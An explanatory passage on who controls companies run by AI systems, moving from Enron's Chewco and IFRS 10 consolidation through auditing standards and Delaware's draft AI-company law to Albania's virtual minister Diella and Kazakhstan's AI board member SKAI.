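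Even so, Powers and colleagues could not be certain that Enron controlled Chewco under the accounting rules of the time. Those rules presumed that a general partner was in control, but the partnership agreement limited Kopper's powers, perhaps enough to rebut the presumption. And if Kopper did control Chewco, he may have been too junior for his acts to count as Enron's. Chewco failed a different part of the test, which concerned money.

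### The 3% rule

Chewco was a special purpose entity, a company or partnership with one narrow task. A business could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it, invested at least 3% of the entity's capital, and kept that money at risk throughout. Someone with their own money at stake has a reason to refuse deals that are bad for the entity. But the rule let the business provide or guarantee the other 97%.

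Enron and Kopper could not find an outside investor. By the end of 1997 they had financed Chewco as follows:

- $240 million was a loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed.
- $132 million was an advance from JEDI, the partnership that Chewco was buying into.
- $11.5 million was supposedly equity from Chewco's own partners.

The total was $383.5 million, so the 3% minimum was $11.505 million, almost exactly the amount of equity. Kopper had put in only about $125,000 of that equity. The remaining $11.4 million also came from Barclays, through loans to Chewco's limited partner and to the company that owned that partner. The documents called the interest "yield", which let Barclays treat the money as a loan while Enron and Chewco treated it as equity. This arrangement was not unusual at the time.

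What ruined the arrangement was that Barclays wanted security. On 30 December 1997 JEDI wired it $6.58 million, to sit in reserve accounts pledged to repay the bank. The cash was Chewco's share of the proceeds from an asset JEDI had sold, and an Enron officer signed the letter allowing Chewco to use it this way. That part of the equity was no longer at risk:

$11.5 million − $6.58 million = $4.92 million, or about 1.3% of $383.5 million.

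Cash from JEDI, the partnership that Enron wanted to keep off its books, covered 57% of the supposedly independent money. Counting the guaranteed loan and the advance as well, Enron and JEDI guaranteed or supplied about $378.6 million of Chewco's $383.5 million, or nearly 99%. If the Barclays money was debt, Chewco had no independent equity.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, reviewed the deal in 1997. Andersen's chief executive later testified that the firm knew a large bank had supplied the $11.4 million but did not know about the cash collateral. The firm's working papers show that it had traced the larger JEDI payment from which the collateral came. Powers and colleagues could not establish what Enron had told Andersen.

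In November 2001 Enron announced that it would consolidate Chewco, and JEDI along with it, from 1997 onwards. Powers and colleagues give these effects:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Reduction as a share | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105m | $28m | 27% | $711m |
| 1998 | $703m | $133m | 19% | $561m |
| 1999 | $893m | $153m | 17% | $685m |
| 2000 | $979m | $91m | 9% | $628m |

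The reductions add up to $405 million, about 15% of the profit Enron had reported for the four years. (The SEC's complaint gives $45 million and $107 million for the first two years.) The debt figures are not cumulative. An equity shortfall of about $6.6 million had kept more than $500 million of debt out of Enron's accounts each year.

### Power, returns and the link between them

A fixed percentage gives people a target to aim for. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), usually called IFRS 10, has no such figure. An investor controls another entity only if it has all of the following:

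1. power over the entity;
2. exposure, or rights, to variable returns from its involvement with the entity;
3. the ability to use its power to affect those returns.

Power means existing rights that give the investor the current ability to direct the "relevant activities", which are those that significantly affect the entity's returns. For a freight company, these might include borrowing, leasing lorries and setting prices. The investor has power even if it has never used those rights. Evidence that it has been directing these activities can help show that it has power, but is not conclusive. Returns are variable if they depend on how well the entity performs. The third requirement distinguishes a principal, who uses power for its own benefit, from an agent such as a fund manager, who uses it mainly for other people.

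Australia has adopted the same rules, and its accounting standards board (AASB) provides guidance on them in *Appendix B*. In most companies, whoever has the majority of the votes has the power, but the guidance also covers entities where shareholders might vote only on administrative matters while contracts settle everything important. An accountant then has to consider the entity's purpose and design, including which risks the founders meant it to take on and who bears them.

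When it is hard to tell whether an investor's rights give it power over an entity, the guidance allows for practical evidence, such as the investor's ability to choose the entity's managers or push through major transactions without a contractual right to do so. This evidence carries more weight than signs of a special relationship, such as the entity's dependence on the investor's technology. A large share of the profit gives the investor an incentive to obtain power but does not prove that it has any.

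Some entities run largely on rules fixed in advance. In an example in the full Australian standard, AASB (2026), an entity buys customers' debts, collects the payments and passes them on to its investors. Nobody makes an important decision until a customer defaults, so managing defaults is the only relevant activity, and whoever directs it has power over the entity. An investor does not control an entity just by helping to design it, but doing so is a good opportunity to obtain the rights needed for control.

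The standard also covers an investor's de facto agents, whatever their contracts call them. A party is a de facto agent if the investor, or those who direct the investor, can direct that party to act on the investor's behalf. Possible examples include the investor's related parties, someone who acquired a stake with the investor's money, and a business that cannot finance itself without the investor's support. The accountant considers the agent's rights and returns together with the investor's own.

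Chewco's manager worked for Enron, Enron guaranteed Chewco's main loan, and JEDI's cash secured most of Chewco's equity. An accountant applying IFRS 10 would therefore probably have counted Chewco's rights in JEDI as Enron's, even if Barclays had put a genuine 3% at risk.

The United States replaced the 3% rule in 2003 with rules on variable interest entities. Broadly, these are entities whose owners have not put in enough money at risk to finance them without further support, or do not have an owner's usual power or share of losses or gains. The rules presume that equity below 10% of assets is too little unless the company can show otherwise, so even a genuine 3% would not have been enough by itself. Since a 2009 revision, the rules have required consolidation by the party that directs the activities most important to the entity's performance and has a potentially significant share of its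 losses or benefits.

### Whether Ms Rao's consultancy controls Harrow

IFRS 10 requires parent entities to consolidate. If Ms Rao held her contract and her profit share in her own name, she would have no published accounts in which to include Harrow. Suppose instead that her consultancy is a company whose contract with Harrow gives it 60% of the profit and the sole right to write the AI's standing instructions. Suppose also that it has to publish consolidated accounts under international standards, which many small UK companies don't have to do.

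The consultancy's returns are easy to establish, since its share rises from £60,000 to £120,000 if Harrow's profit rises from £100,000 to £200,000. Its power depends on how much the instructions decide. If they cover borrowing, leases and the choice of suppliers, the contract gives the consultancy rights over the activities that matter most. Mr Cole's right to refuse a contract could still prevent the consultancy from having control, because a right to block decisions can count against another party's power. But his right counts only if he could use it in practice, which would require him to understand what he was signing.

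The link between power and returns depends largely on who can dismiss the consultancy. If Harrow has a single shareholder who can end the contract without giving a reason, the consultancy is an agent, even with 60% of the profit. Again, the shareholder must be able to do this in practice. They can if another AI system could be running the business within a week, but they may not be able to if only Ms Rao has the instructions and records needed to keep the lorries moving.

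Without such a right, the consultancy looks like a principal, since it would be using its power mostly for its own benefit. Harrow would then be its subsidiary, although the consultancy owns no shares in it. In 2014, the committee that interprets the standard observed that control does not require an investment. If Harrow owed £500,000, the consultancy's accounts would include all of that debt, not just 60% of it. Consolidation would not make the consultancy liable to Harrow's creditors, but the consultancy's own lenders would see what it controlled.

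The answer is less certain if the contract covers only technical support and Ms Rao keeps the password. She could still steer Harrow, but IFRS 10 bases power on rights, and keeping the password without anyone's agreement may not give her any. Practical evidence can help show that someone's rights are sufficient, but it probably cannot replace them. The accounting test is narrower in this respect than the test for the UK's ownership register, which also covers influence that a person exercises without any right.

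She might also try to separate power from returns by holding the contractual right to write the instructions while the consultancy takes the money. The rule on de facto agents makes this difficult. She directs the consultancy and can act on its behalf, so an accountant could count her rights together with its 60%.

Even if nobody has to consolidate Harrow, Harrow may have to disclose its payments to her consultancy in the notes to its own accounts. Accounting rules commonly require a company to disclose its dealings with related parties, which include people who control it or have significant influence over it.

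### Preset rules or a decision-maker

When Harrow's AI buys fuel from Ms Rao's list, it resembles an entity that runs on preset rules. Writing the list would not by itself give her control. But she can still change it, unlike a founder who sets the rules and leaves, and what matters under the standard is the current ability to direct the entity's activities.

The guidance on preset rules is poorly suited to an AI that makes new decisions, such as whether to open a depot in Leeds, because decisions that affect profit then arise every day and not only when something goes wrong. In practice the AI is a decision-maker, but it cannot be an investor under IFRS 10 because it has no rights of its own and receives no profit. The accountant therefore has to look for whoever has the right to direct or replace it, much as with a hired manager.

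The hardest case would be an AI with broad instructions that nobody can change, making important decisions that nobody is entitled to direct. If the shareholders could still replace it, they would probably have power over the firm. Otherwise, IFRS 10 might not identify any controller, and a large share of the profits would not make its holder one.

The developer probably would not have to consolidate Harrow. Harrow's dependence on the developer's technology suggests a special relationship, but a fixed rent gives the developer little exposure to Harrow's profits. A developer that charged a percentage of profit and also wrote the instructions would be in much the same position as the consultancy.

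### When one person dominates a company

Auditing standards contain practical advice on noticing someone like Ms Rao. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 550 Related Parties* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, lists signs that a related party dominates a company:

- The person has vetoed significant business decisions.
- Managers refer significant transactions to the person for final approval.
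- Managers and directors hardly debate the person's proposals.
- Transactions involving the person rarely get an independent review.

Harrow shows at least the third sign, because the AI followed 38 of her 40 messages and Mr Cole signed the results. The FRC also warns that a related party may influence a transaction through an intermediary. Formal approval may be poor evidence in a company that one person dominates, so an auditor should not rely much on Mr Cole's signature.

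A separate standard, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), covers fraud and applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Its text, also available as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires auditors to assume in every audit that managers might override controls, for example by ordering a false entry in the books. Auditors must test accounting entries, look for bias in estimates and consider whether unusual transactions make business sense. The standard's risk factors include domination by one person, difficulty in finding out who has a controlling interest, and weak controls over access to computer records.

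If Harrow's AI also keeps the books, Ms Rao's password could let her override controls without involving an employee. She could tell the AI to record next year's sales in this year's accounts, then delete the instruction. An auditor who tested only the software's ordinary operation might miss the override.

### What the auditor would have to request

At Chewco, the decisive facts were in a side letter and a bank transfer. Harrow's auditor would similarly need more than the standing instructions in force on the day of the visit. A sensible request would cover:

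- the contracts with the developer and the consultancy, including who may change the instructions and who may end each contract;
- every version of the standing instructions, with the date of each change and the account that made it;
- a list of everyone who can log in, reset the password or approve payments;
- all messages to the AI, with evidence that the log is complete;
- the calculation of the 60% share and the bank records of where the money went;
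- a record of what Mr Cole read, changed or refused before signing;
- written statements from Mr Cole and Ms Rao about who controls Harrow and whether there are any side agreements.

The auditor should get the version history and access list directly from the developer, much as auditors get confirmations from banks, because Ms Rao might be able to edit Harrow's copies. ISA 240 already requires auditors to investigate if they have reason to think that someone has changed a document's terms without saying so. Using the history, the auditor could trace a sample of 20 of the 200 decisions back to the message or instruction behind each one. That would not reveal a preference that the developer had trained into the model; detecting one would require technical tests of the model itself.

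Checking individual decisions may not be enough. The FRC notes that where a system processes many related-party transactions electronically, the auditor may also have to test the company's controls over recording them. If Harrow kept no old versions and the developer refused to help, the auditor might be unable to establish who controls the company. The auditor would then have to consider qualifying the audit opinion. A qualified opinion would at least warn Harrow's lenders that evidence about control was missing.

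## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

An auditor can read only the records that exist, and no company law requires Harrow to keep a history of its AI manager's instructions. A draft law in Delaware would require a small group of companies to keep one. A state committee proposed it in June 2026, according to the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware. The bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Because an AI system would lawfully manage the company, the bill has to define how far the owner may interfere and when the owner must pay for the results.

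### One owner and one AI manager

Every AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, who designates an AI agent as manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". Somebody therefore has to set the goals, and the word "routine" allows a human to step in occasionally, though the definition doesn't specify how often would be too often.

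Suppose Harrow were an AIC. Ms Rao messaged its AI about 40 of 200 large decisions, so a creditor could argue that she intervened routinely, that the software therefore did not meet the definition, and that Harrow had no manager. When a company lacks a manager, its member must run the business until it designates a new AI agent. If it doesn't do so within 30 days, Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, could dissolve the company. But the creditor would first have to find the messages, and the draft gives no official the specific job of checking how autonomous an AI manager is after it starts work.

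AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a company can ask for exemptions from particular state rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide on applications, normally within 30 days, and nobody could appeal. Each trial could last up to 24 months. An AIC could test its business only on other organisations, not individual consumers, but it could still harm people who are not its customers, such as a pedestrian hit by one of its lorries.

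### Who would appear in the public file

An AIC's certificate of formation would contain its name, the member's name, the address of its registered office, the name and address of its registered agent (a firm that accepts legal papers for companies), a statement of its purpose, and a statement that an AI agent manages it. The certificate could not contain anything else, so a company could not choose to name its AI's developer or the author of the standing instructions there.

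The draft also provides for a member representative, a human who can act for the member. The registered agent receives this person's name and contact details, but the public file does not include them. By accepting the post, the representative agrees to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, which gives a claimant somebody to contact. However, the representative need not own anything or be able to change the AI, so a hired nominee like Phil Crowshaw of Sark could fill the post.

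The member's identity may reveal little about the people behind it. The AIC chapter allows a human to be the member, but the sandbox chapter admits only Delaware entities and makes the participant the AIC's sole member. During the trial, therefore, every member would be a company, partnership or similar body. Delaware's ordinary limited liability companies (LLCs) do not have to name their owners or managers when they form.

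If Ms Rao set up an LLC called Northgate, and Northgate formed Harrow AIC, Harrow's certificate would name Northgate, and Northgate's would name a registered agent. Federal ownership reporting would not identify Ms Rao either, since it no longer covers US companies. One AIC may not own another, but Ms Rao could place any number of ordinary LLCs between herself and Northgate.

State officials could find out more. The application form requires a human point of contact and the criminal convictions and civil judgments of the applicant's "key personnel". It has no express question about who owns the applicant, but the committee may demand any further information it wants. Before dealing with another business, Harrow would also have to give it the name and contact details of Harrow's member, Northgate, and warn it that Delaware does not endorse the experiment.

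### Changing the AI without amending the agreement

An AIC's operating agreement is a private document that governs relations between the company and its member. Section 81-205 of the Delaware General Assembly draft requires it to summarise the AI agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The member may change any of these without amending the agreement, unless the change would make the summary incorrect.

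A vague summary would therefore give the member much freedom. Suppose Harrow's agreement described "a general-purpose language model, trained by an outside developer, that can sign contracts and make payments". The summary would still be true if Northgate switched to a different developer's model that takes more risks and raised the AI's spending limit from $20,000 to $2 million.

The summary also may not have to cover standing instructions. They are neither training nor an ability, and "structure" is a strained description because engineers usually think of them as text that a system receives. If Ms Rao added the instruction "borrow whenever a bank will lend", she would probably change Harrow's business more than a new model would, but the operating agreement could stay the same.

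This flexibility is practical because developers update their models often. A member who had to amend a legal agreement every time would either produce a lot of useless paperwork or stop updating. A dated log of changes would avoid both problems, and other parts of the draft come close to requiring one.

### Signed records and who can read them

Section 81-301 requires the manager to document any action it takes in a signed record, and section 81-404 requires the same of the member. An electronic signature is enough. If Northgate rewrote the standing instructions, that would presumably count as an action by the member, so there should be a signed record of it. English company law has no comparable requirement for shadow directors.

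These two sections cover actions, though, and do not expressly require anyone to record what prompted those actions. If Ms Rao told the AI to lease a depot, the AI could comply with section 81-301 by recording only that it had signed the lease.

The sandbox chapter is more helpful to an investigator. It defines records to include everything an AI agent "receives as input or creates as output", which covers both standing instructions and live messages. For at least two years after leaving the sandbox, the participant must keep all records that it or the AIC received or produced in the ordinary course of business. A complete archive would therefore contain Ms Rao's 40 messages and the decisions that followed them, whatever office she held. It would not contain a quote that somebody withheld from the AI, or a telephone call in which she told an employee what to type.

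Two years may also be too short, because a dissolved AIC can publish a notice that gives certain claimants three years to sue. If it published the notice as it left the sandbox, Northgate might have lawfully deleted the archive before a claimant sued in the third year.

The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, could demand any record from a participant and inspect it promptly. Under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover records that participants submit or that officials obtain from them, so the public could not demand to see them. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identifies this as an open question about transparency and accountability. Officials could share the records with other state and federal agencies, foreign supervisors and grand juries.

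Some secrecy is reasonable, since standing instructions might reveal a firm's prices or negotiating limits. But that doesn't justify hiding who can rewrite the instructions from a supplier deciding whether to give Harrow 60 days' credit. The supplier could presumably sue and ask a court to order Harrow to produce its own copies of the instructions, but by then it would already have delivered the goods.

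### Capital in place of control

Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is awkward when software makes the decisions. The draft presumes that an AIC knows whatever its AI agent knows or can work out, and that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This attribution test applies only to the company and does not treat the AI's knowledge as the member's.

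To hold the member liable in an ordinary case, a claimant might argue that the company was the member's instrument or had acted as the member's agent. Evidence of control is central to both arguments. Under Section 81-303, neither argument would be sufficient by itself if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act in question. In that case, a claimant would need more than proof that Northgate had dictated all 200 of Harrow's decisions.

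The draft provides two exceptions. A member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, and "wilful" includes conduct that the member should have known was of a prohibited kind. A member is also liable if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. Another section preserves liability under other law for a member's own conduct, so a member who personally lied to a supplier could not use the AIC to avoid liability for the lie.

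To have adequate capital, the AIC must be a going concern, have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and Harrow has liabilities of $300,000. Harrow then needs more than $400,000 in assets. It has $600,000, including enough cash, and meets the other conditions, so the shield protects Northgate.

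Then one of Harrow's lorries causes a crash that will cost $2 million in damages. Liabilities rise to $2.3 million, and Harrow now needs assets of more than $2.4 million, which leaves it at least $1.8 million short. Section 81-402 requires the member to contribute enough to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. Read literally, these sections would make Northgate pay for most of the crash, even though section 81-303 provides that the AIC's debts are not the member's. A court would have to reconcile the three sections, perhaps by holding that the duty to contribute does not cover such losses.

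That would be a strange result for a law meant to limit liability. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would provide the intended protection. The conflict over contributions is one good reason to share her doubt. The conflict matters less if the member has no money, although an applicant to the sandbox must prove at the outset that it is itself adequately capitalised.

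### A member who manages through the AI

No provision stops the member from telling the AI what to decide. The manager has to comply with the operating agreement, which can let the member amend it at any time, so Northgate could write the Leeds lease into the agreement. Harrow would then be an ordinary company whose single owner makes the decisions, except that its certificate would name an AI manager and its liability shield would be stronger than usual.

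The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. But section 81-702 lets only the member sue in the AIC's name, so if Northgate took Harrow's best contract for itself, Northgate would have to sue itself on Harrow's behalf. A court-appointed receiver winding up the company might be able to bring the claim, but the draft does not state this explicitly.

Older partnership law was much harsher on owners who interfered. A limited partnership has at least one general partner, who runs the business and is liable for all its debts, and limited partners, who put in money and can normally lose only that. Under the American Uniform Limited Partnership Act of 1916, limited partners became liable like general partners if they took part in "the control of the business".

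*Holzman v. De Escamilla*, a California case from 1948, shows how the rule worked. Two limited partners in a vegetable farm helped choose which crops to plant and sometimes overrode the general partner. Cheques needed two signatures out of three, so they could withdraw money without him, but he needed one of them to sign. They eventually made him step down as manager. The court held them liable to the farm's creditors. Ms Rao is in a similar position because she shapes the decisions and holds the only password.

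Courts disagreed about whether limited partners were liable if they controlled a business through a company. In *Delaney v. Fidelity Lease* (1975), the Supreme Court of Texas held that they could be, even though they had acted as officers of the company that was the general partner. Two years later, in *Frigidaire Sales v. Union Properties*, Washington's highest court held that two men in much the same position were not liable, partly because the creditor knew it was dealing with a company. The UK Supreme Court later split over the same issue in Mr Holland's case.

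American legislators have since retreated from the rule. The 2001 version of the uniform act abolished it. By then, the owners of an LLC could already manage their business and keep limited liability. Delaware still has a weak form of the rule, under which a limited partner who takes part in control is liable only to people who reasonably believed, because of the partner's conduct, that they were dealing with a general partner. This protects creditors who were misled, but hidden controllers escape liability because creditors never see them act. Britain's Limited Partnerships Act 1907 is stricter and makes limited partners liable for debts incurred while they take part in management.

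A version of the British rule adapted for AICs would remove the liability shield from a member who chose the company's deals. The main objection is that it would also penalize members for supervising the AI. If Northgate saw that the AI was about to send out lorries with faulty brakes, it should intervene at once, without first asking a lawyer whether that counted as management. Legislators could exempt interventions to stop the AI, repair it or comply with the law. Standing instructions would still be hard to classify, because an instruction such as "never borrow more than $50,000" is both a safety limit and a business policy.

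The drafters avoided this difficulty by making the shield depend mainly on capital. That is defensible if the minimum capital would pay for the harm an AIC is likely to do. If the minimum is low, a member could make all the important decisions, attribute them to the AI and leave the creditors with very little.

### An outsider with the password

All this assumes that Ms Rao controls the member. In the original facts she has no shares and no office, and the Delaware General Assembly draft has no rule for outsiders who instruct the manager. The liability shield would not cover her, because it protects only the member. But the draft also imposes no duty of loyalty or care on her, and only the manager and the member must document actions.

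Section 81-112 might occasionally make such a person liable. Somebody who loses money by relying on inaccurate information in a filing can recover the loss from anyone who signed the filing, or caused another person to sign it, knowing the information was wrong. The certificate must state that an AI agent manages the business. If Ms Rao had persuaded Northgate to file that statement while planning to make all the decisions herself, a supplier could argue that she knew it was false. The argument would probably fail in Harrow's case, because the AI made 160 large decisions without a message from her.

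A claimant could also turn to Delaware's general law, which the draft preserves where the two are consistent. In *In re USACafes* (1991), the Court of Chancery held that the directors of a company acting as a partnership's general partner personally owed the partnership a duty of loyalty, because they controlled the partnership's property. This is more favorable to claimants than the English decision in Holland. It would help against the people who run a corporate member, but a court would have to extend it considerably to reach an outsider who has only a password. The claim would also belong to the AIC, and Northgate might not want to bring it.

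### Companies with nobody behind them

Academic lawyers had been discussing AI-run companies for over a decade before Delaware's committee began work. In 2014, Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a way to let software act through a legal person under existing LLC statutes. A founder forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the software decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving a company that has no members but is still bound by its agreement. LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, often 90 days, so Bayern's method works only where the agreement can override that rule.

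In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued that the idea was dangerous. He expected companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. He also thought governments would find a ban almost impossible to enforce, since companies can easily move to another jurisdiction and jurisdictions compete for their fees. Governments, particularly in the United States, also could not tell who controlled the companies they had chartered, so they could not identify the ones with no human in control.

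The same ignorance makes it hard to expose a company that falsely claims no human controls it. A registrar who cannot see who gives the orders at Northgate cannot tell whether they come from Ms Rao, a piece of software or somebody else.

The Delaware draft rules out Bayern's memberless company, because it would dissolve any AIC without a member. Every AIC would have a name on its certificate and an owner with a duty to provide capital. The draft still leaves LoPucki's concern about control largely unanswered, since the name can be that of an LLC with undisclosed owners.

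### The dispute over the draft

The proposal's best-known supporters are Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai. The company encodes laws and regulations into AI systems and leads the partnership developing the framework with the state. In 2023, Nay co-wrote an essay in *Science* arguing that the law in several states did not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge.

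Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that autonomous software will trade regardless of what legislators do. If it trades through a recognised legal entity, its conduct becomes traceable and an injured party has somebody to sue. If it has no lawful home in the United States, they expect the activity to move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee, similarly told colleagues in June that AI agents were already carrying out transactions and that no party was clearly accountable when things went wrong.

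A claimant can already sue an ordinary LLC that uses AI, so an AIC would improve the claimant's position mostly through its capital requirement and records. According to Spotlight Delaware, the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, described the incentive for businesses to apply as a chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. The state also has an incentive, because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting of the state's AI Commission that a new type of company would be a huge benefit to those revenues.

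Several law professors are unconvinced. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia, who sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea a solution in search of a problem and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the aim was to define who is liable. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thought the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject. The Delaware Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements the two had.

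James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Comer criticised the initiative as lacking transparency. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

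Quinn reported that, as of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly. WHYY expects lawmakers to consider it when they return in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house. It would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it.

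## AI systems said to be in charge: a minister, a board member and three businesses

Albania's prime minister, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund and several businesses have already announced AI systems in senior posts, although nobody can yet form a company under Delaware's draft law. Outsiders can compare these announcements with decrees, statutes, leases and criminal charges about the same systems. Such announcements date back to at least 2014, when the press reported that Vital in Hong Kong was the first AI director, although it had only observer status.

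### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as Albania's minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services for the state. Diella had started as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with Microsoft's help and runs it.

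The decree behind the announcement was narrower. In it, on 12 September, President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister, and Article 2 made Rama responsible for Diella. In AI World's translation, Rama "exercises the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning of the Virtual Minister". The version in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* has "Ministry" instead of "Minister", as does the Albanian Government's cabinet list, but Rama is responsible in both versions.

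The president's office said that Article 2 gave the prime minister a specific function and that Begaj would appoint the ministers later, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* Diella was not among the 16 ministers he then appointed. When journalists had asked Begaj earlier whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. The German broadcaster DW reads Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every cabinet member to be a natural person, and concludes that Rama controls an entity with no legal existence.

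The government replied to its critics in a speech given to parliament in Diella's name on 18 September, arguing that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", and that Diella was "not here to replace people, but to help them". Semini (2025) reported the speech for the Associated Press in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because the first defends the idea that an AI system can hold a minister's office, while the second describes an assistant, which would not need to hold one.

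Article 2 settles who is politically responsible, but not who may change Diella's instructions or whether anyone keeps the old versions. Rama presumably does not edit the instructions himself. AKSHI's staff are in a position to, much as Ms Rao is at Harrow. However, Rama could order a state agency to hand over a password more easily than Mr Cole could get one from Ms Rao.

### The criminal case at the agency

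SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, is investigating whether AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, broke the rule that bidders for public contracts must be treated equally, and whether she did so as part of a structured criminal group. Gazeta Jon's *Dosja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026) names Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri among the other suspects. The case also includes accusations of unlawful competition through violence, unlawful detention and money laundering, though not every suspect necessarily faces all of them.

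Prosecutors accuse the businessman Agasi of leading a group that aimed to control public tenders and of extending his influence into AKSHI and the state police, according to *BIRN* (2026), an investigation by a network of Balkan reporters. Prosecutors also suspect that the criteria in several high-value tenders favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

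Karçanaj was under house arrest until her lawyers appealed and the High Court eased the restrictions. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported on 6 October 2026 that she had to check in with the judicial police twice a month and could not leave the country, and that the authorities had taken her passport. Six days later she spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' offices. The same newspaper's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* adds that the authorities arrested Agasi in late August. *Dosja Agasi-Hyseni/ SPAK* (2026) shows that prosecutors were still setting out their suspicions about his contacts abroad in November, so the case against both of them still consists of allegations.

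*Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. That goes further than the reported accusations, which concern people and tenders. None of them is that anyone used Diella to award a contract.

The suspicion about criteria still applies to any AI system that assesses bids. If an official requires bidders for a software contract to have installed one particular product in at least five ministries, and only one company has, an AI that applies the criteria perfectly will reject everybody else. Its records would show an impartial assessment, and nobody would have told it who should win. An investigator would have to find out who wrote the criteria and why, just as before Diella existed.

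Diella's public work does not make clear whether it decides anything about procurement. In November 2026 Rama said that Diella would guide people who had trouble with e-Albania, from finding a service to completing the forms, and that 19 services had become easier to use, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi*. Later that month Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reported. A help desk could guide users in this way, and a spokesperson could present the model. Outsiders can read the decree and try the website, but to learn whether Diella influences who wins contracts they would need the tender files, including the scores it gave and any changes officials made to those scores.

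### SKAI's seat on the board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's stakes in the national companies, and the government is its only shareholder. On 26 September 2025 the government elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced it as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". The Prime Minister's office repeated the claim about voting rights when the board first met with SKAI.

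SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM and analyses the fund's documents, including every board decision since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telephone company in the fund's portfolio. The fund presents this as a security measure because the data stays in Kazakhstan. It also means the fund, its shareholder and one of its companies control everything SKAI depends on, which is odd for an independent director. A human director whose work depended on Kazakhtelecom would have to declare an interest if the board were deciding whether to sell the company.

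The main legal obstacle to the AI's appointment to Samruk-Kazyna's board is Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies*, under which only an individual may be a board member. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), a note by a Kazakh law firm, examines whether the fund is exempt. A separate law governs the fund and overrides the general law on companies where the two differ. When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund cited a provision of that separate law under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder.

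Ospanov points out that this provision determines who elects the directors but not who is eligible. If it removed the requirement that directors be human, it might also let the government elect a company to the board, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow. His reading seems the better one, because a rule that lets a shareholder choose the directors would not normally let it choose anyone or anything the law excludes.

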